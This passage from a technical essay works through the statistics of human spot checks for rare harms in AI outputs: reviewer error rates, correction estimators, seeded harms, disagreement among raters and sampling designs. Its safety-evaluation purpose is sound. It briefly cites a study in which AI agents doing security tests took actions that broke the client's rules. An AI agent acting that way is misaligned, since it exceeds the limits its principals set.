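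Kaur also acknowledges that the user queries represent only ordinary use, while real traffic includes deliberate attacks, which the test sets might closely resemble. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. A developer with access to its own traffic can avoid much of this problem by sampling it, although old logs may not represent future users.

### Judging agents that act over many steps

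An agent may take dozens of actions to complete one task, and each action depends on the ones before it. The natural unit of judgment is therefore the whole run, from a fresh start to the end of the task. Reviewers mark a run as harmful if any step did harm. If they read 100 runs of 50 steps each and find no harm, they have 100 trials, not 5,000, and the rule of three puts the harm rate below about 3% per run. Treating the steps as independent would give a bound of 6 in 10,000 per step, which the data don't support.

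Kaur applies the same reasoning to people who attack a model to test it. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial needs a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Agents that share a memory or exchange messages also belong to one trial, because one agent's mistake can spread to the rest.

Longer runs have more opportunities for harm, so a harm rate per run is hard to interpret without the length and type of task. Both settings should be tested on the same tasks with the same step limit. Runs of the same task can still resemble one another, in which case the design effect applies with the task in place of the prompt. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a safety study of tool-using agents, handles this by calculating the effect of each intervention within each tested behavior, then resampling whole behaviors, with all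 their records, to estimate the uncertainty.

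## Reviewers who miss harms or raise false alarms

The sample sizes so far are for reviewers who judge every output correctly. Real reviewers pass some harmful outputs and flag some harmless ones. A reviewer's sensitivity, Se, is the share of harmful outputs the reviewer flags, and specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless outputs the reviewer passes. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, comparing quantiles 0.2 and 0.1 takes about 831,000 judgments per setting instead of 37,100. False alarms cause most of the increase because harmless outputs far outnumber harmful ones.

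### From the harm rate to the flagged rate

Some flags are correct, and an output has probability Se·p of receiving one, where p is the harm rate. Others are mistakes about harmless outputs, with probability (1 − Sp)(1 − p). The flagged rate f is the sum:

$$f = \mathrm{Se}\,p + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-p)$$

At quantile 0.1, 10 of every 10,000 outputs are harmful. Reviewers flag 8 of these, along with about 100 of the 9,990 harmless outputs, so about 93% of the flags are false. At quantile 0.2, they flag 4 harmful outputs and about 100 harmless ones. The harm rate is twice as high at quantile 0.1 as at 0.2, but the number of flags is only about 4% higher.

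Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same formula for language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. They show that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is low, and too low when the true rate is high. With the error rates assumed here, the flagged rate overstates any harm rate below 4.8%. The flagged rate is about 11 times the true harm rate at quantile 0.1 and 21 times at quantile 0.2.

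To find the new sample size, the developer puts the flagged rates, 0.01079 and 0.010395, into the sample-size formula in place of the harm rates. The difference between them is the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1:

$$0.79 \times 0.0005 = 0.000395$$

The noise term grows fourteenfold, from 0.0014988 to

$$0.01079 \times 0.98921 + 0.010395 \times 0.989605 \approx 0.02096$$

The number of judgments per setting is then

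$$n \approx \frac{6.183 \times 0.02096}{0.000395^2} \approx 831{,}000$$

Reviewers would flag about 8,970 outputs at quantile 0.1 and 8,640 at quantile 0.2. The test has to detect this difference of about 330 flags, even though roughly 8,300 of the flags at each setting are false alarms.

Changing one error rate at a time shows how unequal their effects are:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Judgments per setting |
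|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 37,100 |
| 80% | 100% | 46,300 |
| 100% | 99% | 536,000 |
| 80% | 99% | 831,000 |
| 80% | 99.99% | 54,100 |

If reviewers miss a fifth of the harms, validation takes about a quarter more judgments. A false-alarm rate of 1% adds far more because it is ten times the harm rate at quantile 0.1. False alarms are a minor problem only when they are much rarer than the harms.

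### Clean sheets from imperfect reviewers

The two errors also have different effects when the developer wants to bound a single setting's harm rate. If reviewers miss harms but never raise false alarms, the chance that they flag nothing in n outputs is (1 − Se·p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% turns the rule of three into

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n\,\mathrm{Se}}$$

If reviewers catch 80% of harmful outputs, showing that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,745 outputs with no flags, instead of the 2,995 needed if reviewers caught every harm. A developer who ignored the missed harms and stopped at 2,995 would claim an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 when the data supported only 1.25 in 1,000.

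At 99% specificity, reviewers would flag about 30 of 2,995 harmless outputs on average, and the chance that they would flag none is less than 1 in 10 trillion. A system that never did harm would therefore almost certainly fail a test that allows no flags. If the developer counted all 30 flags as harms, the upper bound on the harm rate would be about 136 in 10,000, more than 13 times the limit. For a harmless system to have an 80% chance of passing, the reviewers' false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.75 in 10,000.

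### A second review of every flag

The remedy that needs the fewest extra judgments is to have a second person review each flagged output and count it as harmful only if both flag it. If the second reviewer has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, the false-alarm rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, because both must wrongly flag the same output. Sensitivity also falls, from 80% to 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

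The confirmed flag rates are then about 7.4 in 10,000 at quantile 0.1 and 4.2 in 10,000 at quantile 0.2, and comparing them takes about 70,000 outputs per setting. The second reviewers read about 1% of these outputs, which adds roughly 1,500 judgments across both settings. Adding this second review saves more than 90% of the reading that a single review would require.

Confirming flags also makes it possible again for a review to end with no harms recorded. With 64% sensitivity, the developer needs about 4,680 outputs with no confirmed flag to show that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000. A completely harmless system would pass this test about 63% of the time.

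Most of the saving depends on the reviewers making independent mistakes, but an ambiguous output that misled one person may well mislead another. If the second reviewer repeated 20% of the first reviewer's false alarms instead of 1%, the combined false-alarm rate would be 20 in 10,000, and the comparison would need about 300,000 outputs per setting. The second reviewer should therefore judge the output without seeing the first reviewer's reasons. A clearer written definition of harm may also reduce shared mistakes.

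Reviewers can also miss the same harms. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. They missed the same target both times 12.8% of the time, almost twice the 6.8% predicted by chance. This overlap slightly helps a confirmation rule, because the second reviewer is more likely to notice a harm that the first noticed, but it hurts a scheme in which two people read everything so that one can catch what the other missed.

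That scheme is inefficient here even without overlap. If two people read every output and a third checked anything either had flagged, sensitivity would rise to about 77%. The comparison would need about 65,000 outputs per setting, only slightly fewer than before, but each would need two readings. The developer would do better to use the extra readings on new outputs.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

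Instead of removing false alarms, a developer could try to subtract them. Solving the flagged-rate formula for p gives an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease surveys with imperfect tests:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat f + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}$$

The numerator subtracts the false-alarm rate from f̂, the observed share of outputs flagged, and the denominator rescales the result to correct for reviewers' errors. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the denominator is zero when Se = 1 − Sp. Reviewers then flag harmful and harmless outputs equally often, so their flags carry no information about the harm rate.

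The developer also has to estimate the error rates. Suppose reviewers judge m₀ outputs known to be harmless and m₁ known to be harmful. In large samples, the variance that Lee and colleagues give is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2}$$

The three terms in the numerator reflect uncertainty about the flagged rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. For a rare harm, p² almost eliminates the third term, while (1 − p)² leaves the second nearly intact. To estimate a 1% false-alarm rate with a standard error of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs

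$$m_0 = \frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{0.0001^2} = 990{,}000$$

or about a million outputs known to be harmless. At quantile 0.1, those million labels would still contribute more uncertainty to the estimate than 30 known harms would.

If specificity were estimated from only 1,000 known harmless outputs, that uncertainty alone would give the corrected harm rate a standard error of about 40 in 10,000, four times the harm rate at quantile 0.1. The corrected rate can also be negative, which Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) report is a common problem in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*. Even if the developer knew both error rates exactly, a check of 1,000 outputs at quantile 0.1 would give a negative harm rate about 36% of the time. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's confidence interval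 performs poorly.

The correction works much better for common outcomes. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge accepts 30% of answers, and about 200 human-labeled answers are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. An interval 10 points wide would be useless for a harm that occurs 10 times in 10,000 outputs.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that another method, prediction-powered inference, has a smaller variance in large samples. It starts from the flagged rate and subtracts the average error found in a random sample of correctly labeled outputs. A tuned version adjusts how much weight the flags receive. Their variance formulas give the following requirements for a standard error of 1 in 10,000 at quantile 0.1, even if ordinary reviews were unlimited and free:

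| Method | Correctly labeled outputs needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | about 1,610,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | about 1,009,000 |
| Counting harms among the correctly labeled outputs and ignoring the flags | about 99,900 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | about 94,000 |

The first two methods are far worse than ignoring the ordinary reviewers, and the best method saves only about 6%. When 93% of flags are false, they add very little to a set of correct labels. If the developer can label 100,000 outputs correctly, it should simply count the harms among them.

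Comparing two settings avoids part of this problem. If the error rates are the same at both settings, subtracting one corrected harm rate from the other cancels the false-alarm rate:

$$\hat p_1 - \hat p_2 = \frac{\hat f_1 - \hat f_2}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}$$

The developer can then test which setting does more harm without measuring specificity. With single reviews, it still needs 831,000 judgments per setting, because false alarms add noise even when they cancel out on average.

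### Whether people miss more harms when harms are rare

A sensitivity of 80% may be optimistic for a reviewer who reads a thousand harmless outputs between harmful ones. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found similar effects in searches of baggage scans, skin lesions and road scenes.

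Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were detectable.

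The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, so the sessions differed in more than rarity. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Data from an airport-screening game cover rates closer to the harm rates in the running example. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches by players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reviewers of AI outputs caught only 27% of harmful outputs, showing a harm rate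 below 1 in 1,000 would take about 11,100 outputs without a flag. Game players are a weak guide to trained reviewers, but the figures suggest that reviewers may miss a rare kind of harm even when they regularly find other kinds.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people are less willing to say a target is present when targets are rare, but that rarity has no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from other items. The shift in willingness was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, though signs of publication bias suggest the true effect may be smaller. Few of the studies used targets rarer than 1%. An experiment by Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, suggests instead that people miss rare targets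 mainly because their attention lapses.

It is unclear how far this applies to judging text. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right, and reviewers in a spot check usually get no such feedback. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people broadened it to include borderline items. Deciding whether an answer is harmful resembles sorting at least as much as searching. Reviewers who rarely see harmful answers could therefore raise more false alarms instead of missing more harms, and false alarms would be the worse mistake in a spot check.

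Few studies have directly measured how well people review AI outputs. In *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), five people each reviewed 100 records of AI agents carrying out security tests and marked any action that broke the client's rules. All five agreed on whether a violation had occurred in 68 of the 100 records. A reviewer's F1 score against the majority of the other four averaged 0.78. F1 combines the share of the majority's violations that the reviewer found with the share of the reviewer's flags that the majority supported. These figures measure agreement, which the next section covers, rather than sensitivity or specificity. They also don't measure how people perform when harms are rare, because a majority of reviewers found a violation in 74 of the 100 records.

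### Measuring sensitivity with seeded harms

To measure sensitivity directly, a developer needs to check the outputs that reviewers passed as well as those they flagged, because any missed harms are among the passed ones. In Caldwell and colleagues' audit of their automated judge, an expert checked 50 records that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had passed. The expert found 36 violations, all among the flagged records, so the estimated sensitivity was 100%. But finding no violations in 50 passed records is compatible with violations in up to 5.8% of all passed records. Since the judge passed nearly three times as many records as it flagged, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 82%.

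Such an audit would take far more reading for rare harms. If reviewers catch 80% of the harms at quantile 0.1, only about 2 in 10,000 of the outputs they pass are harmful. A developer can avoid searching the passed outputs by seeding: hiding known harmful outputs among the ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewers flag. The developer removes the seeds before calculating the harm rate.

If reviewers find all 30 of 30 seeded harms, the 95% lower bound on sensitivity comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three:

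$$\mathrm{Se}^{30} = 0.05, \qquad \mathrm{Se} \approx 0.905$$

If reviewers find 29, the lower bound on their detection rate is about 85%, and if they find 24, it is about 64%. A developer who uses the 90.5% bound in the rule of three needs about 3,310 outputs without a flag to show that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000. However, the bounds on the detection rate and the harm rate each have a 5% chance of being wrong. Allowing 2.5% for each keeps the combined chance within 5% and raises the requirement to about 4,170 outputs.

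Seeded harms may be easier to find than real ones. Someone has already recognized every seed as harmful, so the seeds exclude harms nobody has noticed. Suppose reviewers catch every blatant harm but only 60% of subtle ones, and half of the real harms are subtle. Their true sensitivity is 80%, but they would score 30 out of 30 on a set of blatant seeds. Evans and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including mammograms in which an earlier radiologist had overlooked a cancer that was visible in hindsight. A developer could likewise seed harms that earlier reviewers missed.

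Seeding can also change what reviewers notice. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for two rare targets, the letters T and O, among similar shapes. Adding 50 seeded searches to 150 ordinary ones helped students find a letter in the ordinary searches, but only if that letter had appeared in the seeds. If all of a developer's seeds are instructions for making weapons, a high score is weak evidence that reviewers would notice dangerous medical advice.

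The developer should therefore seed every kind of harm that matters and keep seeding throughout the review. Five kinds of harm with 30 seeds each would require 150 seeds. In a check of 3,745 outputs at quantile 0.1, these would raise the share of harmful outputs from 0.1% to about 4%, which might make reviewers unusually alert. The seeds would be easier to hide in a review of 70,000 outputs, where they would raise the share only to about 0.3%.

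Airport security has used seeding for years. Becker and colleagues describe a system that projects images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, tells screeners at once when they have found one, and sends those who perform poorly for retraining. Seeding has a mixed record of improving detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and others tried, only bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. In a spot check, seeding is more useful for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it.

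### Error rates that differ between settings

False alarms cancel out of a comparison only if they are equally common at both settings. Suppose 5 of every 10,000 outputs are harmful at each setting, but reviewers wrongly flag 1.05% of harmless outputs at quantile 0.1 and 1.00% at quantile 0.2, perhaps because the outputs differ in tone. With 831,000 judgments per setting, the test would show more harm at quantile 0.1 about 93% of the time. Reading more outputs would make this mistaken result more likely.

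The error can also hide a real difference. Suppose outputs at quantile 0.1 are harmful twice as often as those at 0.2, but the false-alarm rate at 0.1 is 0.95%. Reviewers will flag about 103 of every 10,000 outputs at 0.1 and 104 at 0.2, so the more harmful setting will look slightly safer. Differences in sensitivity can also hide the extra harm. Stronger optimization at 0.1 might have made harmful answers more plausible and so harder to catch. If reviewers catch only 40% of the harms there but 80% at 0.2, they will find equal numbers at both.

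*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one set of estimated error rates to two models biases the comparison if the judge's error rates differ at all between them. Dividing by Se + Sp − 1 magnifies the bias. In one test, language models judged two other models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, Se + Sp − 1 was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. A comparison that used the same correction for both models favored the wrong model with high confidence. The same algebra applies to human reviewers.

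Fiedler recommends estimating Se + Sp − 1 separately for each model and checking whether the two values differ. This would detect a difference as large as the one in the biology test, but not the smaller differences that matter for rare harms. A difference of 5 in 10,000 in specificity changes Se + Sp − 1 by 0.0005, whereas Fiedler's confidence intervals for the difference on the biology questions were more than 0.3 wide.

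Reviewers can still react to an output's length, tone or confidence when they don't know which setting produced it. Having a second reviewer confirm every flag gives more protection, because it makes false alarms rare at both settings. If the reviewers err independently, false-alarm rates of 1.00% and 1.05% fall to 1.0 and 1.1 in 10,000 after the second review. That gap is about 0.1 in 10,000, while the real harms differ by 3.2 in 10,000. A second review can't correct the results if reviewers catch a larger share of the harms at one setting, so the developer should also add known harms written in the style of each setting and compare how many the reviewers find.

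## Reviewers who disagree about what is harmful

Sensitivity and specificity make sense only if every output either is or isn't harmful. But careful readers who understand the task can still disagree. Suppose 30% of them would call a crude joke harmful. If a developer shows it to three random readers, at least one will object 66% of the time, a majority will object 22% of the time, and all three will object 3% of the time. The developer has no single true harm rate to estimate until it chooses a rule for combining the readers' verdicts.

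The number of readers is part of the rule because it affects how often a majority objects. A majority of 15 random readers would object to the same joke only 5% of the time, because a larger panel's majority is more likely to match the majority of the whole population, which doesn't object.

### Mistakes, unclear definitions and differing values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement over safety labels to mistakes, unclear policies and differing values. Better training can reduce mistakes, and a developer can rewrite an unclear policy. If reviewers hold different values, the developer has to decide whose judgments count.

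The researchers studied DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations with AI systems, giving 43,050 verdicts. They fitted a simple set of rules to each person's verdicts and compared it with rules fitted to expert labels. Some people had mistakenly marked conversations unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the AI's response. Others objected when the AI changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the policy didn't clearly cover. Judgments also differed between groups. College-educated raters judged a suggestion of tea for a cough unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less judged it safe.

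These rules are guesses about people's reasons. Oesterling and colleagues tested whether such rules predict how raters react to edited text, but they used only language models as raters. They acknowledge that clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

A developer can get more direct evidence of why reviewers disagree by hiding some disputed outputs in a later batch for the same reviewers. A reviewer who made a careless mistake will often change the verdict, while one who holds a different view will usually repeat it. Someone who misread the instructions will also repeat the verdict, so the developer should ask for a short reason too.

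Splitting a broad question can remove some disagreement. In *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), people judged safety and cultural appropriateness separately. Advice to give someone a clock is physically harmless, but in Chinese-speaking cultures the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral. Reviewers who are asked only whether the advice is "harmful" could reasonably answer either way.

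### Majority votes and shared blind spots

When disagreement comes from mistakes, a majority vote can help a great deal. Suppose three reviewers judge each output, each with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and err independently. The majority catches a harm if all three flag it or exactly two do:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

The majority wrongly flags a harmless output with probability

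$$0.01^3 + 3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 \approx 0.0003$$

Sensitivity therefore rises from 80% to about 90%, and specificity from 99% to 99.97%. Comparing quantiles 0.2 and 0.1 then takes about 59,700 outputs per setting, compared with 831,000 for single reviewers. If a third person reads only the outputs on which the first two disagree, as in Ziegler and colleagues' study of story snippets, the comparison takes about 121,000 judgments per setting. Having a second reviewer confirm each flag still takes fewer, about 71,000.

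The gain depends on reviewers making different mistakes. If all three miss the same fifth of the harms and wrongly flag the same 1% of harmless outputs, their majority vote has the same 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity as a single reviewer.

Even a small overlap in reviewers' false alarms greatly increases the number of outputs needed. Suppose all reviewers wrongly flag the same 0.2% of harmless outputs, and their remaining false alarms are independent. Each reviewer still has 99% specificity, but the majority's false-alarm rate rises from 3 to 22 in 10,000. The comparison then needs about 177,000 outputs per setting, three times as many as with independent errors.

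Language models on a panel may overlap in their judgments more than people do. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers. Pairs of AI reviewers shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with about 3% for pairs of human reviewers. This is only indirect evidence about shared errors, since two reviewers may raise the same criticism because it is right.

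### Estimating each reviewer's error rates

If several reviewers judge the same outputs, a statistical model can estimate their error rates without anyone supplying the correct answers. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard model in 1979 to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). It assumes that reviewers err independently once the true label is fixed. For harmful and harmless outputs, the probability of a set of verdicts x₁ to x_M, where 1 means flagged, is

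$$p\prod_{m}\mathrm{Se}_m^{x_m}(1-\mathrm{Se}_m)^{1-x_m} + (1-p)\prod_{m}(1-\mathrm{Sp}_m)^{x_m}\mathrm{Sp}_m^{1-x_m}$$

where p is the harm rate and each reviewer m has a separate sensitivity and specificity. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the model to label videos of people for signs such as boredom, describes the usual procedure. The program guesses the correct labels from the verdicts, uses them to calculate each reviewer's error rates, and then uses the error rates to improve the labels. It repeats the last two steps until the error rates are low enough or it reaches a set number of rounds.

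The model can improve on a plain majority vote because it accounts for how rare harm is. At quantile 0.1, with the error rates above, an output that all three reviewers flag is harmful 99.8% of the time. An output that two flag and one passes is harmful only 56% of the time, but a majority vote would still label it harmful.

The model has very little data on rare harms. In 10,000 outputs at quantile 0.1, about ten are harmful. Even if those ten were already identified, the estimate of a reviewer's sensitivity would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take 64 harms, so each reviewer would have to read about 64,000 outputs. Seeding the sample with 64 known harms gives the same precision with far less reading. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the general model often overfits small datasets.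 A simpler version gives each reviewer one accuracy for both kinds of output, but when harms are rare, that figure would almost entirely reflect performance on harmless outputs.

The model also can't detect shared mistakes when there are only three reviewers. Three reviewers produce eight possible patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns, so no data are left to test the independence assumption. If all three reviewers wrongly judge 0.2% of harmless outputs to be harmful, the model will count those outputs as harms. It will estimate a harm rate of about 29 in 10,000 at quantile 0.1 instead of 10, and a reviewer sensitivity of about 95% instead of 80%.

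### Why agreement statistics mislead

Developers often report how frequently reviewers agree, but for rare harms this says little about how good the reviewers are. Suppose two independent reviewers have the usual error rates and the harm rate is 1 in 1,000. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P_o = 0.001\,(0.8^2+0.2^2) + 0.999\,(0.99^2+0.01^2) \approx 0.9799$$

They agree on 98% of outputs, but two reviewers who passed everything without reading it would agree on 100%.

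Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Each reviewer flags 1.079% of outputs, so two people who flagged that share at random would agree with probability

$$P_e = 0.01079^2 + 0.98921^2 \approx 0.97865$$

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e} = \frac{0.97990-0.97865}{1-0.97865} \approx 0.06$$

A kappa of 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.06 looks very poor. If half the outputs were harmful, the same two reviewers, with the same skill, would have a kappa of 0.65 because there would be far more harms for them to agree on.

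Kappa can rise even when the review gets worse. If both reviewers wrongly flag the same 0.2% of harmless outputs, as in the earlier example, kappa rises from 0.06 to 0.24 because they now make many of the same mistakes. A developer should report the counts behind kappa. In 100,000 outputs, the independent reviewers would both flag about 74, of which 64 would be harmful, and would disagree on about 2,010.

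### How much people disagree about AI outputs

Published agreement figures come mostly from prompts chosen to cause trouble, so they don't predict agreement on ordinary traffic, but they do show that disagreement can persist among qualified people. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared eight-factor rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. The intraclass correlation, here roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from the responses rather than the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40.

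The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described different approaches to care. One put safety first, another stressed keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that adding raters would not resolve such disagreement. Three people can't show how the profession divides, but a majority vote of three would depend on which psychiatrists were hired.

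Differences between demographic groups can be small on average and still change results. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues collected ratings from 637 people on 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images. About 20 to 30 people, sometimes more, rated each pair, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Reliability was only 0.24, partly because the researchers had favored pairs on which earlier raters were split. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Both gaps were narrower when people judged how harmful others would find the image. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also found that women gave higher average harm scores than men.

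Rastogi and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters tended to flag 24 to 28 of the 450 pairs about bias (more than 5%) that panels of everyone else passed. The effect would probably be much smaller on ordinary outputs, but even an effect a hundredth as large as this one would match the difference in harm between quantiles 0.1 and 0.2. The developer should therefore give both settings the same mix of reviewers.

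Parrish and colleagues had three local raters judge each response in six Asian countries and territories. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows more than two raters. Alpha was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones, but different people rated the two sets, so language may not be the cause.

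Writing more detailed rules doesn't guarantee agreement either. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from regulations in 13 language settings, keeping only items on which at least four of five language models agreed. Ten people then judged each item in a sample of 80 per language. Their verdicts matched the models' labels 81.6% of the time, even though the test excluded items that divided the models.

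### More outputs or more reviewers per output

With a fixed number of judgments, a developer can cover more outputs or have more people read each one. Suppose K randomly chosen reviewers judge each output, and B is the total number of judgments. If θ is the share of all reviewers who would flag a given output, the variance of the average flagged rate is

$$\frac{K\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta) + \mathrm{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}{B}$$

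The variance grows with K, so one reviewer per output is best for estimating this average. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rating n documents once gave more stable system rankings than rating n/2 documents twice.

Other studies recommend more reviewers because they measure something else. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, tested how well models reproduce human ratings and found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be the better use of a fixed budget. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons using real ratings and showed that the best split between items and raters depends on the measure. Comparing the whole spread of ratings on DICES-350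 worked best with 100 raters per conversation, while measuring accuracy against the most common verdict on a set of social media comments worked best with one rater per comment.

In a spot check for rare harms, one reading per output is enough, except for flagged outputs, which a second reviewer should confirm.

The total number of reviewers also matters, because each person's habits affect every output they read. Suppose reviewers' false-alarm rates average 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. With only ten reviewers, the flagged rate has a standard error of about 16 in 10,000, however many outputs they read. Pandita and colleagues found that allowing for such habits raised the number of ratings needed on the social media comments from 500 to 2,500 for some measures. When two settings are compared, most of this error cancels if each reviewer judges as many outputs from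 one setting as from the other.

### Comparing settings under several rules

The choice of rule can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose the running example also includes crude jokes that 30% of people consider harmful. Quantile 0.2 produces 5 clear harms and 40 such jokes per 10,000 outputs. The proxy score penalizes the jokes, so quantile 0.1 produces 10 clear harms but only 20 jokes. If three random reviewers judge every output and make no mistakes, the average number of harms recorded per 10,000 outputs is:

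| Rule | Quantile 0.2 | Quantile 0.1 | Setting with less recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer objects | 31.3 | 23.1 | Quantile 0.1 |
| A majority objects | 13.6 | 14.3 | Quantile 0.2, barely |
| All three object | 6.1 | 10.5 | Quantile 0.2 |

The "any reviewer" and unanimous rules give opposite answers, and a check of about 51,000 outputs per setting has 80% power to find a significant difference under either. Under majority voting, the difference is so small that detecting it would take about 3.7 million outputs per setting. A developer who reported only the majority vote would probably find no significant difference and might conclude that the settings are equally safe, even though they do quite different kinds of harm.

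Reviewers also make mistakes, which affect the voting rules very differently. If each of three reviewers correctly clears 99% of harmless outputs and their errors are independent, at least one would wrongly flag about 297 of every 10,000 harmless outputs. Requiring a unanimous vote would almost never flag a harmless output, but it would catch only 51% of clear harms. Before applying the "any reviewer" rule, the developer should ask reviewers to reconsider their own flags without telling them how the others voted.

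As with the choice of statistical test, the developer should choose one rule before the review and base the main result on it, but report the results under all three. Requiring the same setting to pass a 5% test under every rule doesn't raise the chance of a false alarm. A setting that passes all three tests is the safer choice whichever rule people prefer.

If the ranking changes with the rule, collecting more judgments won't settle which setting is safer. The developer should count the disputed outputs separately and decide how much they matter. In this example, moving from quantile 0.2 to quantile 0.1 adds 5 clear harms and removes 20 crude jokes per 10,000 outputs. Quantile 0.1 is less harmful overall only if one joke counts for more than a quarter of a clear harm.

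## Sampling designs that need fewer human judgments

Randomly sampling outputs from each setting is an inefficient way to compare quantiles 0.1 and 0.2. Half the outputs at quantile 0.2 come from the same top tenth that quantile 0.1 draws from, so reading them doesn't help distinguish the two settings. Nearly all the outputs are also harmless. A developer can use far fewer than 37,100 judgments per setting by choosing which outputs people read, as long as the calculation accounts for that choice.

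### Comparing slices of nested quantiles

The top fifth of base-policy outputs, from which quantile 0.2 picks, consists of quantile 0.1's top tenth and the next tenth. If a is the harm rate in the top tenth and b is the rate in the next tenth, then

$$p_{0.1} = a, \qquad p_{0.2} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad p_{0.1}-p_{0.2} = \frac{a-b}{2}$$

The settings therefore differ in harm only if the two slices do, and reviewers can compare the slices directly. In the running example's worst case, every harmful output ranks in the top tenth, so *a* is 1 in 1,000 and *b* is zero.

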